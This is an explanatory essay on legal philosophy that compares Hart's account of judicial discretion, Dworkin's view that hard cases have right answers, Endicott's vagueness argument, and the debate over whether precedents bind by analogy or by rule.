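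Cricket can survive some bad rulings, but if the scorer regularly ignores the scoring rule and the players accept it, they are no longer playing cricket. Judges could also combine to disregard even the clearest Acts of Parliament. If everyone accepted this, the law would be whatever the judges decided, as in a game of "scorer's discretion". Hart says this possibility doesn't show that it has already happened. People might all stop keeping promises one day, but promises still bind them now. A standard for judges exists as long as most of them comply with it and treat departures as wrong. An individual judge helps to maintain the standard, but she did not create it and cannot discard it by herself.

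Hart's test is whether a ruling can be wrong even when nobody can overturn it. A court that used the ban on vehicles to fine a woman for walking her dog would clearly be wrong, even if its judgment were final. The test is less helpful with the woman on the mobility scooter. Hart says that the scoring rule also has open texture, so the scorer sometimes has to choose, and that its settled core distinguishes cricket from the game of "scorer's discretion". A sceptic could accept this and still argue that judges follow the rule in its core and decide as they like everywhere else. A judge's choice also matters more than a scorer's because it can become a precedent. Hart still has to explain what limits that choice when the core does not settle the case.

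### Narrowing and widening a precedent

Hart pairs each source of doubt about precedent with a fact that limits it. Lawyers have no single method for finding a precedent's rule, and no wording of the rule is uniquely correct. But the headnote, a short summary at the top of the law report, is usually correct enough, and lawyers often agree that a particular wording will do for the case at hand. Later courts may narrow or widen the rule they take from a precedent, but the precedent still binds them.

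In his notes, Hart's example of narrowing begins with *Tulk v. Moxhay* (1848), which concerned the garden in Leicester Square, London. An earlier owner had promised to keep it as an open garden. Moxhay bought it knowing about the promise and wanted to build there, but the court held him to the promise. More than thirty years later, in *London and South Western Railway v. Gomm*, a man bought land knowing that an earlier owner had promised to sell it back to a railway company on demand. The court refused to hold the buyer to that promise, and confined the rule in *Tulk* to promises that restrict how an owner uses land.

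Widening a rule removes one of its restrictions. If the rule from the scooter case was "no petrol scooters on the path on Sundays", a later court may decide that the day is irrelevant and fine someone who rode on a Saturday.

The court can use either power when the woman arrives on her electric mobility scooter. It could start from "no petrol engines on a crowded path", drop the word "petrol", and fine her. It could also start from "no motors on a crowded path", add an exception for people who cannot walk far, and let her go without a fine. The man on the petrol scooter still owes his fine either way, so neither step contradicts the precedent. Hart's account allows both steps and doesn't specify which one the court should take.

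The new rule may also increase or reduce how much later judges have to decide. Shiner (2011), in *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, points out that one cannot work out which in the abstract. An exception for people who cannot walk far settles the woman's case, but the next court will have to decide what distance counts as far.

Hart calls both powers creative and compares the courts to an agency that makes rules under powers delegated by a legislature. He also insists that centuries of this activity have produced a great many rules as definite as any in a statute. Judges often say that only Parliament can now change these rules, even when the merits of the case before them point the other way.

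### What makes the choice more than a whim

According to Hart, a judge in an unsettled case adds it to a line of earlier cases because of resemblances that she can reasonably defend as legally relevant and sufficiently close. Her conclusion is "in effect a choice", but it need not be arbitrary or irrational. Hart says the criteria of relevance and closeness depend on many factors that run through the legal system, and on the aims one can attribute to the rule. He does not try to describe these criteria, which he says would mean describing whatever is peculiar to legal reasoning. He later admitted that the book had said "far too little" about how judges reason.

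Hart had said more in 1956, in a paper for a Harvard discussion group that was first published as *Discretion* (2013). It begins with five questions, including what discretion is, whether a legal system has to tolerate it, and how to limit any harm it does. Dajović sets out Hart's answers in *Hartʼs judicial discretion revisited* (2023). A guest who takes a martini because he prefers it to sherry is not exercising discretion, since he offers no principle for his choice. Someone who stands up for the national anthem isn't either, because a clear rule determines what to do.

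Discretion comes between these, and Hart illustrates it with a young hostess giving her first dinner party. She is deciding whether to use her old silver knives, which would look splendid but are heavy, rather blunt and a little showy. She wants a handsome table and comfortable guests, but no rule ranks one above the other, and she can't be sure how the evening will turn out. She does know that an ugly table or miserable guests would count as a failure. So she thinks through what might happen and weighs the considerations, and Hart thinks it more natural to call her decision wise or unwise than right or wrong.

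If someone criticises her afterwards, she can point to the success of the dinner. Hart calls this vindication. She can also justify her decision by showing that she considered what mattered and struck an impartial compromise. Dajović argues that a judge can only use justification, and cannot defend a ruling by its effects. That is true when the judge rules, but later courts may well count a precedent's bad effects against it.

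A judge might let the woman on the mobility scooter in because she makes no noise and has no other way to get round the park. Another might fine her because the path was crowded and even a slow machine can knock over a child. Both rulings could be justified in Hart's sense, but not a ruling that let her in because she reminded the judge of his aunt. The choice is bounded because the judge must exclude irrelevant grounds, weigh the relevant ones and give reasons that others can criticise. It is still a choice because two judges can do all this conscientiously and disagree.

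Hart also thought that what a decision-maker should consider depends on their job. Consistency with the rest of the legal system matters a great deal when a judge is trying to apply a rule, but it may matter very little when a legislature has openly left a question to someone's discretion. Lacey (2013), in *The Path Not Taken*, finds this attention to institutions almost unique in Hart's work and asks why he never built on it. The idea was probably his best starting point for explaining which resemblances between cases are relevant, because a court's role gives it a reason to disregard some that would interest a legislator.

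The weakest part of the account is its appeal to reason. Hart says that discretion requires principles "deserving of rational approval", but does not explain how to recognise them. Dajović notes that a racist can also decide on principle, and answers on Hart's behalf that modern legal systems reject such principles, so their judges may not rely on them. But if a legal system contained racist principles, a judge could apply them carefully and consistently, and Hart's account of how judges should decide would not clearly rule this out.

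### Does Hart concede too much?

Hart writes that courts "perform a rule-producing function" where precedent leaves the law open, and that their discretion may be very wide. In a postscript to the book, he also writes of gaps in the law. Shiner thinks this language damages Hart's case, since a judge in a gap would seem to have no law to reason from. Hart does say in the postscript that judges in this position still consult existing law for analogies and underlying principles. But he held that this only postpones law-making, because different principles may support competing analogies. The judge then has to choose between them "like a conscientious legislator", by her own sense of what is best.

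Shiner thinks this comes close to saying that no legal standard governs the choice. He also thinks it assumes, as formalists and sceptics do, that premises give no argument for a conclusion unless they entail it.

Shiner himself replies that a court narrowing or widening a rule has a legal duty to consider the earlier decisions and to argue from their similarities to the new case and their differences from it. This is reasoning, though not deduction. On this reading, Hart means only that such cases call for judgment, the weaker of two senses of discretion that Dworkin later contrasted. Shiner regularly gives his students both definitions along with Hart's chapter and asks which kind of discretion Hart had in mind. They always split, but tend to favour the weaker sense.

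Scholars disagree in a similar way about the 1958 essay in which Hart first published the vehicle example. Gerald Postema, a historian of legal thought, reads it as "settled-meaning positivism", a view that reduces law to the settled core of its rules. Kasatkin (2024), in *Revisiting Legal Positivism*, considers the label unwarranted. The label fits the 1961 chapter badly, because Hart says there that precedents bind courts even while the courts are reshaping them, which would make little sense if law consisted only of the settled core.

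The reply shows that Hart's judge may not decide as she pleases, since standards bear on her choice throughout, but it does not show that those standards always settle the case. After consulting them all, she may still have two outcomes she could defend equally well, and Hart denies that the law must contain a ranking of the principles behind them.

Hart even agrees with the sceptic in a few places. Before 1950, it was unclear whether England's Court of Criminal Appeal could depart from its own precedents when someone's liberty was at stake. That year, the court ruled in *Rex v. Taylor* that it could, and later courts have treated this as law. Hart thinks the court claimed a power that became lawful because the claim succeeded. In his view, saying that the court had always had this power would only make things look tidier than they are. He adds that courts can succeed in such claims largely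 because of the prestige they have earned by following rules everywhere else.

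## Dworkin's view: the record of cases has a best reading

Hart thought a judge could consult every relevant standard and still find two outcomes equally defensible. Ronald Dworkin, an American philosopher who succeeded him in his chair at Oxford, thought this would almost never happen. On Dworkin's view, the woman on the mobility scooter either has a right to use the path or doesn't, even before a court hears her case, and the judge's job is to find out which. Even if no statute or precedent mentions anyone like her, he thought, the community's past decisions commit it to principles that determine what it owes her.

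### Rules and principles

In "The Model of Rules" (1967), Dworkin argued that Hart had overlooked legal principles. A rule applies in an all-or-nothing way. If a statute requires two witnesses for a will, a will with one witness is invalid. A principle, such as the maxim that nobody may profit from their own wrong, gives a reason for a decision without requiring it. The law sometimes lets people profit from a wrong, as when a trespasser occupies land openly for so long that he becomes its owner. Other considerations outweigh the principle in such cases, but it remains part of the law.

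Dworkin argued that principles have a dimension of weight, which rules lack. When two rules conflict, lawyers have to drop one or write an exception into it. A judge faced with conflicting principles instead asks which matters more in the circumstances, and the principle that loses may prevail in the next case.

His best-known example was *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), in which a New York court refused to let a young man inherit under the will of the grandfather he had murdered. Dworkin first described this as a principle overriding a clear rule, since the statute on wills made no exception for murderers. Christie (1968), in *The Model of Principles*, rejected the whole framework and disputed this account of the case. The US Supreme Court had already denied insurance money to a beneficiary who murdered the insured, and courts had long set aside wills obtained by fraud. In *Law's Empire* (1986),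 Dworkin instead presented the case as an attempt to find out what the law on wills already was.

If principles are part of the law, a judge who has run out of rules still has law to apply. But Hart could accept that. The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro, in *Hart Dworkin Debate*, points out that Hart never claimed that law consists only of rules in Dworkin's sense. Berman (2021), in *The Challenge of Non-Lexical Determination*, thinks Hart's model has room for principles but has difficulty explaining how they operate. Dworkin had a difficulty here too. Nobody has produced a list of legal principles with their weights, so he needed some other way for a judge to decide how much each one counts.

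### Two kinds of discretion

Suppose a lieutenant tells a sergeant to take his five most experienced men on patrol. The sergeant must judge what counts as experience, and another might choose differently, but he has a standard to apply and can get it wrong. Dworkin called this discretion in a weak sense. In another weak sense, an official has discretion when he has the final say, as Hart's scorer does. If the lieutenant says to take any five men, the sergeant has discretion in the strong sense, because his orders contain no standard for choosing. We could still criticise him for choosing stupidly or out of spite, but not for disobeying.

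Dworkin held that judges have only the weak kinds of discretion. A judge who weighs principles is applying a standard that takes judgment, like the sergeant looking for experienced men. In a later reply to his critics, Dworkin described two ways they might resist his view, and he thought neither would succeed. They could show that judges who appeal to principles are only exercising discretion, or they could find an accepted test that identifies which principles count as law.

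The example of the sergeant doesn't settle the matter, because an order can be partly open. Two men may be equally experienced, or one may have served longer while the other has seen more fighting. If the order doesn't specify which kind of experience matters, it guides most of the sergeant's choice but gives him no standard for filling the last place. Hart could say the same of the law and a judge. To rule this out, Dworkin had to show that the law's standards leave a judge only one outcome.

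### The chain novel

In *Natural Law Revisited*, Dworkin (1982) compares judges to a group of novelists who write one book together. The first writes a chapter and passes it on, and each of the others adds a chapter that should make the book as good as it can be. They have to produce a single novel, so nobody may start a new story about different characters with the same names.

Suppose one novelist receives the opening of *A Christmas Carol*. She could treat Scrooge as a man born wicked, or as a good man corrupted by the values of a capitalist society. If the chapters about his early life rule out inborn wickedness, she has to give up the first reading. If both readings fit the text equally well, she chooses the one that makes the better novel, and her choice will probably depend on what she thinks people like Scrooge are like. The choice is harder if she prefers the reading that fits the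 text slightly less well. She then has to decide whether a deeper view of human nature makes the book better even though a few incidents will look like mistakes.

A judge's interpretation has the same two dimensions, fit and justification. Fit is how much of the record of past decisions the interpretation can account for without the judge having to dismiss decisions as mistakes. Justification is how good the record looks, as a matter of political morality, under that interpretation. The judge asks which principles best justify what courts and legislatures have done, and then applies those principles to the new case.

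A complete answer would have to justify the entire legal system, from the constitution down to the details of contract law. Dworkin invented a judge with superhuman powers, Hercules, who could do this. Real judges justify only the part of the law nearest to their case, but they should be ready to look further when someone suggests that their conclusion conflicts with another part.

### McLoughlin v. O'Brian

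Dworkin's main worked example in *Law's Empire* is Mrs McLoughlin's case, which the House of Lords decided in 1982. A road accident killed one of her children and injured her husband and several of her other children. She was not there, but about an hour and a half later she saw the survivors, still covered in dirt and oil. She sued for the emotional injury this caused her. Earlier courts had compensated people for foreseeable emotional injury at the scene of an accident, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 5 Dworkin, selections from Law's Empire*, but they had not yet tested a claim for injury suffered elsewhere and later.

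Hercules considers six principles that might explain the earlier awards. Christie's 1987 review, *Dworkin's "Empire"*, sets them out with Dworkin's reasons for rejecting some of them.

| Possible reading of the earlier cases | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| People have a right to compensation only for physical injury | It contradicts the earlier awards |
| People have a right to compensation for emotional injury at the scene, but not for emotional injury suffered later | It draws an arbitrary line and states no principle of justice |
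| People should receive compensation where this would reduce the cost of accidents or make the community richer | It appeals to policy, not to anyone's rights |
| People have a right to compensation for every direct result of carelessness, however unlikely | It survives at first, but Dworkin finds two others more plausible |
| People have a right to compensation for any injury the careless person could reasonably have foreseen | It remains a serious candidate |
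| People have that right unless it would impose a ruinous burden out of proportion to the careless person's fault | It remains a serious candidate |

Only the first reading clearly fails on fit. The second matches all the earlier awards, since everyone compensated had been at the scene. Dworkin rejects it because it gives no reason why distance from the accident should matter. That is also a sensible objection to the sceptic's rule that motors are forbidden in the park until the end of May. But the objection requires the cases to express a principle, so the outcomes alone rule out fewer readings than one might expect.

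The third reading fails because Dworkin thought courts should decide only on principles, which concern individuals' rights, and not on policies, which concern goals for the community as a whole. The fourth reading makes people pay for even the most unlikely results of their carelessness, which goes further than awards for foreseeable injuries require.

The two serious candidate principles may well lead to the same result for Mrs McLoughlin. They would lead to different results if a coach driver's brief inattention caused a crash and two hundred relatives hurried to the hospitals. If foreseeability is the only test, every relative with an emotional injury can recover damages. If there is an exception for ruinous burdens, the driver may not have to pay them all. An award to someone who stood beside a wrecked car doesn't show which principle is right. Hercules has to decide whether it is just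 to ruin someone for a brief lapse in order to compensate every victim in full. Christie notes that Dworkin was hesitant to choose between them.

Christie also can't see how the exception for ruinous burdens differs from what most people would call policy. The Law Lords themselves disagreed about the role of policy. Lord Scarman and Lord Bridge rejected the argument that a ruling for Mrs McLoughlin would open the floodgates to other claims. Lord Edmund-Davies thought the suggestion that courts could not consider policy was new and contrary to settled law. Two years later, Scarman and Bridge joined a judgment that sharply limited a local authority's liability for financial loss. The judgment distinguished a precedent directly on point because the owner in that case was a person, whom a defective building might injure, while the owner in the new case was a charitable foundation.

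This is good evidence that English judges did not reason as Dworkin recommended. He could reply that he was describing how judges should decide cases, and he treated whether they do so as a separate question. But the distinction between principle and policy has to exclude one of his six readings, and Christie is right that the distinction looks too unclear to do that reliably.

### Why continue a mistake?

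Someone who thinks the earlier awards were wrong may see no reason to extend them. Dworkin imagines a judge who believes that nobody should receive damages for emotional injury, because such claims encourage fraud and raise insurance premiums. A mother sues after hearing by telephone that a careless driver has run over her son. Higher courts have compensated relatives who saw an accident, and this judge can't overrule them. Because two mistakes seem worse than one, she could decide that only those who see an accident may recover.

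Dworkin answers that a government has two duties: to adopt just laws, and to extend whatever laws it adopts equally to everyone. The mother may have no moral right to a system that compensates emotional injury. But if the system compensates people who see an accident, and there is no relevant difference between seeing and hearing, she has a right to the same treatment. A judge who refuses her claim denies her, for no good reason, a benefit that other people receive.

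The duty of equal treatment explains why past decisions can bind a judge who disagrees with them, but it helps her only if she can tell which cases are alike. If seeing an accident is worse than hearing about it, and that difference matters, the mother has no complaint. The duty doesn't settle whether the difference matters, so the judge must again rely on the best justification of the earlier awards.

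### How much the cases constrain

Dworkin accepts that when several readings fit the past cases, the judge's own morality plays a large part in the decision. He describes two judges who disagree about whether a speeding driver must compensate someone who was walking where most drivers speed. One thinks pedestrians should look out for themselves, and the other thinks they may assume that drivers will obey the law. He says it would be artificial to describe this as a disagreement about fit.

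But the record can still rule out the reading a judge prefers. If courts have ruled for the makers of defective products in a long, unbroken series of cases, a judge who believes in strong consumer rights cannot claim to find those rights in the record. On her reading, almost every decision would be a mistake, and the law would look worse.

The constraint is weaker when a judge can isolate the decisions she dislikes. Suppose courts have always held that clients may not sue their lawyers for negligence, although patients may sue doctors. Some people justify this by saying that lawyers owe their duties to the court. A judge who finds this unconvincing can still accept it as part of the law, but then she attributes to the law a principle she thinks is wrong. Or she can call the line of cases a mistake, but that makes her predecessors look unprincipled and treats the lawyer in front of her worse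 than earlier ones. Dworkin says she must decide which is the greater flaw.

Dworkin suggests that judges might require a reading to fit the record reasonably well before they consider its moral merits. But he also says that a morally much superior reading may face a less strict test of fit. The judge's morality therefore affects how much of the record she has to respect, as well as which reading she chooses among those that respect it. A judge who thinks majority rule is tyranny might sincerely set the threshold so low that every statute passed by a bare majority counts as a mistake. Dworkin admits that nothing in his theory prevents this. He replies that no theory can make bad judges decide well, and that appeals and careful appointments are the protection against them.

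Dworkin's better reply is that having to find the best justification is itself a constraint. A judge who dismisses a line of cases commits herself to a view about when courts may do that, and she must believe the view is right in general, not just convenient in the case before her. If she dismissed the lawyers' cases because they conflicted with the rest of negligence law, she must also dismiss cases that create a similar conflict but protect someone she favours. Dworkin concedes that judges have plenty of room to deceive themselves, but he thinks they can usually tell whether they or their colleagues have met this standard.

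This reply rebuts the charge that judges do as they please. The consumer-rights judge will have to rule against her own wishes, and others can check her judgments against each other. But two judges could each apply their own theories faithfully for thirty years and still disagree about the coach driver. Consistency constrains each judge separately, so it doesn't show that both would find the same answer in the record.

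### Is disagreement evidence that there is no answer?

In 1978, Dworkin wrote that cases with no right answer would be "extremely rare", if there were any. Christie thinks Dworkin quietly abandons this position in *Law's Empire* by conceding that good judges who use his method will often reach different results. Christie sees little point in saying that a right answer exists if nobody can establish what it is.

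Disagreement does not show that there is no answer, since historians disagree about plenty of things that definitely happened. Concluding that neither judge can be right requires the further assumption that nothing is true unless someone could prove it to every rational person. Dworkin points out that nobody can prove that assumption to every rational person either. Christie's point about the practical consequences is stronger. A litigant who loses because her judge has the wrong political theory gains little from there being a right answer if no court can identify it with certainty.

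Dworkin distinguishes two kinds of sceptic about right answers. An external sceptic says that no moral or literary judgment is objectively true, but usually continues to make such judgments. Dworkin thinks this scepticism doesn't affect how to decide a case, much as someone who denies that chess is a battle between light and darkness still plays it the same way. An internal sceptic argues from within the practice that a question has no right answer. For example, Dworkin thinks there is no right answer to whether Hamlet and Ophelia were lovers before the play begins, because the play's value doesn't depend on it. He had to give a reason based on what makes the play good, and he expects the same kind of reason from anyone who says that a legal question has no answer.

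According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of *Justice for Hedgehogs*, one of his last books, Dworkin does not oppose internal scepticism as a whole, because it always assumes that some moral convictions are true. So he can allow that an occasional case has no right answer. In 1982 he accepted that a judge might search diligently and find two readings of the emotional-injury cases equally strong, but he thought this "very unlikely".

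### The quietest rave

Endicott's argument in *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication* (1997) doesn't depend on scepticism about morality. A 1994 British statute lets the police order the organisers of a night-time gathering to turn off amplified music if its loudness, duration and timing are likely to cause "serious distress" to local people. Endicott imagines an organiser who keeps most of Shropshire awake, refuses to stop, and is convicted. At his next event he turns the volume down by an amount too small for anyone to notice, and the court convicts him again, and he continues in this way at later events.

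If no imperceptible change can make the difference between guilt and innocence, the courts will eventually convict him for playing "Greensleeves" on a personal stereo. To avoid that absurd result, they must at some point acquit him for playing music that nobody could distinguish from the music they last convicted him for, so wherever they stop, they treat two like cases differently.

Dworkin had answered an earlier version of this objection. He argued that judges could adopt a rule that a statute applies only where it is true that its words apply, which would exclude borderline cases. The philosopher Joseph Raz objected that the line between clear and borderline cases is also not sharp. Dworkin replied that his opponents called a statement about a borderline case neither true nor false, so they had already admitted that it wasn't true, and this was enough to exclude the case under his rule.

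Endicott accepts that this defeats the opponents' formula and argues that they should never have used it. At some moments in the evening it is unclear whether it is dusk or dark, but there is no third state between them. Similarly, people should say it is unclear whether the music at a borderline rave causes serious distress, rather than say it is "not true" that it does. Dworkin's rule then gives no definite instruction, because it is also unclear whether its condition is met.

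Hercules might do better by asking what the statute is for. If it protects people's sleep, he can ignore complaints about bad taste and take account of how thick the walls are. But Endicott argues that interpretation cannot remove the problem, and it is hard to see how a principle about sleep could pick out one exact volume. Some philosophers hold that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can know. On that view, there would still be a right answer, as Dworkin claims, but no judge could ever find it by interpretation.

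Endicott proposes that a vague word applies to whatever is sufficiently similar to its paradigms, the clear examples of its use. Deciding how much similarity is sufficient often involves a judgment about what matters. He also argues that some of these comparisons are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale ranks them. For example, one party might play deafening music for twenty minutes at eleven o'clock, while another plays moderately loud music until dawn. The first is more like a typical rave in volume and the second in duration, and there may be no fact about which is more like one overall.

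Endicott concludes that courts cannot always decide by giving effect to the law and cannot always treat like cases alike. He thinks judges have a separate duty to resolve disputes, even when the law doesn't determine the result. His argument doesn't challenge clear cases, and he is cautious about how common unclear ones are. If he is correct, Dworkin could still be right about most hard cases, but not all of them.

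### What a right answer would require of values

For every hard case to have a single right answer, one reading must be better overall whenever the leading readings favour different parties. If they all favour the same party, none has to be better than the others. For one reading to be better overall, there must be a fact about how much fit is worth giving up for a given gain in justice, and about how to rank values such as the victim's claim to compensation and the careless driver's claim not to be ruined. The ranking must be precise enough to leave no borderline cases, and it must hold for every judge, whatever their political theory.

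Endicott observes that Dworkin's theory assumes the political virtues that make law legitimate are commensurable. Dworkin's remark that ties are very unlikely gives this assumption little support, because incommensurable values are not tied, however rare exact ties may well be in a legal system with thousands of decisions. Philosophers have a simple test for the difference. Suppose a judge finds neither the foreseeability reading nor the reading with an exception for ruinous burdens better than the other. Someone then improves the exception slightly, so that victims receive a little more and the careless driver is no worse off. If the two readings had been exactly tied, the improved one would now be better, so if the judge still can't say that it is, they were not tied.

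Dworkin could answer that one reading was better all along and the judge failed to see it. The test cannot rule this out, because a judge who doesn't know the ranking would respond in the same way as one who has no ranking to find. Reading more cases may not help her, because each past decision shows only how one court resolved the conflict between these values, not whether there was a correct way to resolve it.

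## Whether a case can bind without a rule: the dispute over analogy

Hart's judge extends a line of cases because the new case resembles them, and Dworkin's judge looks for the principle that explains what they have in common. Many lawyers have traditionally thought that resemblance can be enough by itself. On their view, a judge sees that the facts of a new case are like those of a decided one and decides it the same way, without needing a rule that picks out the features that matter. Lloyd Weinreb, in *Legal Reason* (2005), traces this ability to an innate human capacity to recognise the general in the particular. The American legal theorists Larry Alexander, Emily Sherwin and Frederick Schauer have led the opposition to this view.

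Alexander and Sherwin accept that precedents bind. In *Bad Beginnings*, Alexander says that a precedent can justifiably constrain later courts to the extent that the first court laid down a rule for them. If the court that fined the man on the petrol scooter announced a rule against motors on the path on Sundays, later judges should interpret and apply that rule. Alexander and Sherwin (2004) defend this model in *Judges as Rulemakers*, while admitting that it seems to make the law resistant to change. They deny that a judge can set the announced rule aside and reason from the facts and outcome alone.

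### Why similarity seems to need a rule

Any two cases are alike and unlike in countless ways, so the rule theorists ask how a judge can tell which similarities matter without a rule. Schauer and Spellman, in *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience*, illustrate the problem with a 1914 case in which the Supreme Court of California held that the owner of an elevator owed passengers the highest degree of care. Courts already demanded this of common carriers, businesses such as railways that transport the public. The court never explained what elevators and railways had in common, but a note in the *Yale Law Journal* explained the next year that passengers in both have to trust the operator with their lives. Critics of analogy say this judgment about policy came first and the similarity followed from it, so anyone who accepts the policy can apply it to elevators directly.

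Alexander and Sherwin turned the objection into a dilemma, which Rigoni (2014) quotes and then attacks in *Legal Rules, Legal Reasoning, and Nonmonotonic Logic*. If a judge uses rules or principles to work out which similarities matter, those rules or principles decide the new case and the outcome of the old one adds nothing. If she relies on intuition, nobody can predict or detect any constraint on her. Alexander and Sherwin add that people give judges authority to turn shared values into decisions, and that they might as well have tossed a coin if a judge can't explain, even in principle, how she did this.

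Schauer's *Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) About Analogy* makes the psychological objection that a precedent binds a judge even when she disagrees with it, whereas people can usually choose their analogies. In an example Rigoni uses to explain this, a president who wants to invade Iraq compares it to Germany in the 1930s, while one who is undecided might think of Vietnam and hold back. Schauer doubts that a president who had decided against invading would ever change his mind because of the German comparison, since his decision would already have led him to prefer a different one.

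The power to distinguish seems to make matters worse, because any two cases differ in some fact, and a judge who may distinguish a precedent on any difference can escape every precedent. One could require her new rule to preserve the old outcome, as later courts in the park must let the scooter rider's fine stand. Alexander and Sherwin reply that she can always do this by writing the old case into her rule as an exception, such as by allowing all motors on the path except petrol scooters ridden by men on Sundays. They conclude that distinguishing a precedent is no different from overruling it, which means rejecting it as wrong.

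### Continuing someone else's list

Alexander also argues that past mistakes make it impossible to reason from outcomes. He imagines a zoologist who takes over a project of sorting animals into fish and mammals and has to accept his predecessor's list as authoritative. The predecessor classed the flounder, mackerel, whale shark, whale and porpoise as fish, and the elephant, bat, kangaroo and pig as mammals. The zoologist has to classify a seal. Alexander says he can only do so arbitrarily, because he needs the correct principles of classification and the list contradicts them. The zoologist's answers may also depend on the order the animals arrive in, since a decision about seals would affect later ones about sea otters, beavers and bears.

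Judges who reason from past outcomes are in the same position, because some of those outcomes were surely unjust. Moral philosophers also test principles against judgments about examples, in a method called reflective equilibrium, but they can give up a judgment that conflicts with a good principle. A judge who reasons by analogy has to treat the precedents as fixed, and knows them only through opinions written by judges who had a particular rule in mind when they chose which facts to record.

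The zoologist's list is more useful than Alexander allows. Someone who ignores zoology will notice that everything on the fish side has fins or flippers and never leaves the water, and that nothing on the mammal side fits either description. A dolphin therefore belongs with the porpoise, whichever feature the predecessor was using. The seal is difficult because it has flippers but comes ashore to breed, so the two features give different answers. A list of outcomes can settle a new case without anyone knowing the rule behind it, provided that every plausible rule gives the same answer. Someone must still judge which rules are plausible, because the list does not show that.

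### From poison to motor cars

In *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning*, first published in 1948, Edward Levi described reasoning from case law in three steps. A judge sees a similarity between two cases, states the rule inherent in the earlier one, and applies that rule to the later one. Because the similarity comes before the rule, later judges restate the rule as they notice new similarities, so legal categories change as judges use them.

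Levi's best-known example is a series of cases about whether a careless manufacturer of a dangerous object has to compensate an injured person who did not buy it from him. Nineteenth-century courts usually said no, because they thought a manufacturer owed care only to people he had a contract with.

In *Thomas v. Winchester* (1852), a dealer labelled a jar of poison as a harmless medicine. The jar passed through other sellers to a woman who became ill, and New York's highest court held the dealer liable because his mistake had put lives in imminent danger. The earlier cases did not require this result, and the usual rule would have denied liability. The court added that the builder of a defective wagon would still owe nothing to a stranger who hired it and was hurt.

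In 1870 the same court refused to hold a manufacturer liable for a defective wheel on a circular saw, and in 1873 it refused again over a steam boiler that exploded. The poison case did not settle either dispute, since saws and boilers can kill but are not harmful by nature. After these rulings, a lawyer could reasonably have said that the exception covered only things like poisons, explosives and weapons.

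*Devlin v. Smith* (1882) undermined that reading. A contractor had built a defective scaffold for a painter, and the court held him liable to the painter's workmen, although it could have followed the boiler case. In 1909, the same court held the manufacturer of a large coffee urn liable when the urn exploded in a restaurant. The urn and the scaffold were both made for other people to use or stand near, and both would endanger those people if the maker was careless, even though an exploding urn looks far more like an exploding boiler than like a scaffold.

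In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), a car wheel made of defective wood collapsed, and the owner, who had bought the car from a dealer, sued the manufacturer. Of the precedents Alexander lists, those against liability involved a horse-drawn carriage, a circular saw, an oil lamp, a steam boiler and a soldering lamp. Those in favour involved a coffee urn, a bottle of hair wash, a bottle of aerated soda, the mislabelled poison and the scaffold. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held Buick liable, even though a car looks much more like a carriage than like a bottle of hair wash. He reasoned that anything reasonably certain to endanger life if negligently made is a thing of danger. He distinguished the saw case because the buyer had known about the defect, and the boiler case because the buyer had tested the boiler.

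If the test is danger to users, the urn and scaffold cases strongly supported Cardozo, because a car is at least as dangerous as an urn. But those cases did not require him to adopt that test, and one judge dissented. Cardozo conceded that the later cases might have extended the rule in *Thomas*, and said the court was committed to the extension.

The series gives each side some support. Nobody could have deduced Cardozo's rule from the poison case, and the court had real alternatives at every step, as the rule theorists would expect. But no earlier court had stated his rule in that form. He reached it partly by asking what the urn and the scaffold had in common, and any rule he chose had to account for those cases. Levi described a cycle in which judges build a concept, keep it fixed for a time and then break it down, and he placed *MacPherson* in the last phase. But he did not explain how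 judges recognise the similarity that starts the process, as *Analogy Reversed* notes, and other scholars take him to rely on intuition. His history therefore does not resolve Alexander and Sherwin's dilemma.

### Agreeing without a theory

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) argues that people who disagree about fundamental principles can still agree on the result of a case and on a modest reason for it. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular.

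Alexander illustrates the idea with three English cases about lost property. Courts had let a man keep banknotes he found on a shop floor, but had awarded gold rings found at the bottom of a pool to the landowner. In 1945, a court had to decide who owned a brooch found in a window frame of a requisitioned house whose owner had never lived there. A libertarian and a utilitarian might never agree about what justifies private property, but they could agree that the brooch was more like the banknotes than the rings. The court awarded the brooch to the finder.

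This is a believable account of how judges with different philosophies reach a decision together. It is less helpful for deciding whether the old cases bind them. If they all like the outcome, the precedents haven't forced any of them to accept a decision they would otherwise have rejected. If one judge thinks the brooch is more like the rings, the others' agreement does not show that she is wrong.

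Sunstein accepts that the judge needs a principle. In *Analogical Reasoning* (2021), he divides the process into five steps and says the crucial and most difficult one is finding a principle that explains why the law treats the earlier case as it does. The judge may discover or create this principle while comparing the cases. Sunstein still disagrees with the rule theorists about whether the principle has to exist before the comparison and how general it must be.

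### Rigoni's defence

Rigoni thinks that an analogy can bind a judge if something determines which similarities count and by how much. He calls this a similarity metric. Let *s* measure how alike two cases are in some feature, and let the weight *w* measure how relevant that feature is. The total similarity between a precedent *p* and a new case *c* is then

S(p, c) = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

The judge must follow *p* if the total is high enough and no other precedent scores as high or higher. In Rigoni's example, Betty complains that Abel's adult bookshop is a nuisance, and in the only precedent a court held that such a shop was not a nuisance. The earlier plaintiff was a man, but the plaintiff's sex has a weight of zero. If the two cases are otherwise similar enough, a judge who thinks all such shops are nuisances must still rule for Abel.

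The critics will ask where the weights come from. Rigoni's best answer is that a principle can determine what counts as similar without determining the outcome. Suppose that danger to neighbouring children matters in nuisance cases, and that adult video shops pose the same danger as adult bookshops. If nothing else distinguishes them, courts must treat the two alike, but only the outcome of the earlier case settles whether they are nuisances. The elevator case works the same way. Passengers trust both elevator and railway operators with their lives, which is a reason to treat elevators like railways, and the railway cases supply the standard of care. So the earlier outcome adds something, contrary to the first half of the dilemma.

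Rigoni answers the other half of the argument by saying that people can train their intuitions. A baseball player may be unable to explain how he catches a fly ball, but his coaches have shaped his technique, and trying to catch the ball with his teeth would still be wrong. Similarly, experienced lawyers agree that a plaintiff's name is irrelevant, even if they couldn't list everything that is relevant. Alexander and Sherwin can't easily object, because they also appeal to know-how when they answer puzzles about which rule someone is following, such as plus or quus. Rigoni similarly replies to Schauer that if a judge's wishes can affect which similarities she notices, they can also affect what she takes the earlier court's rule to be.

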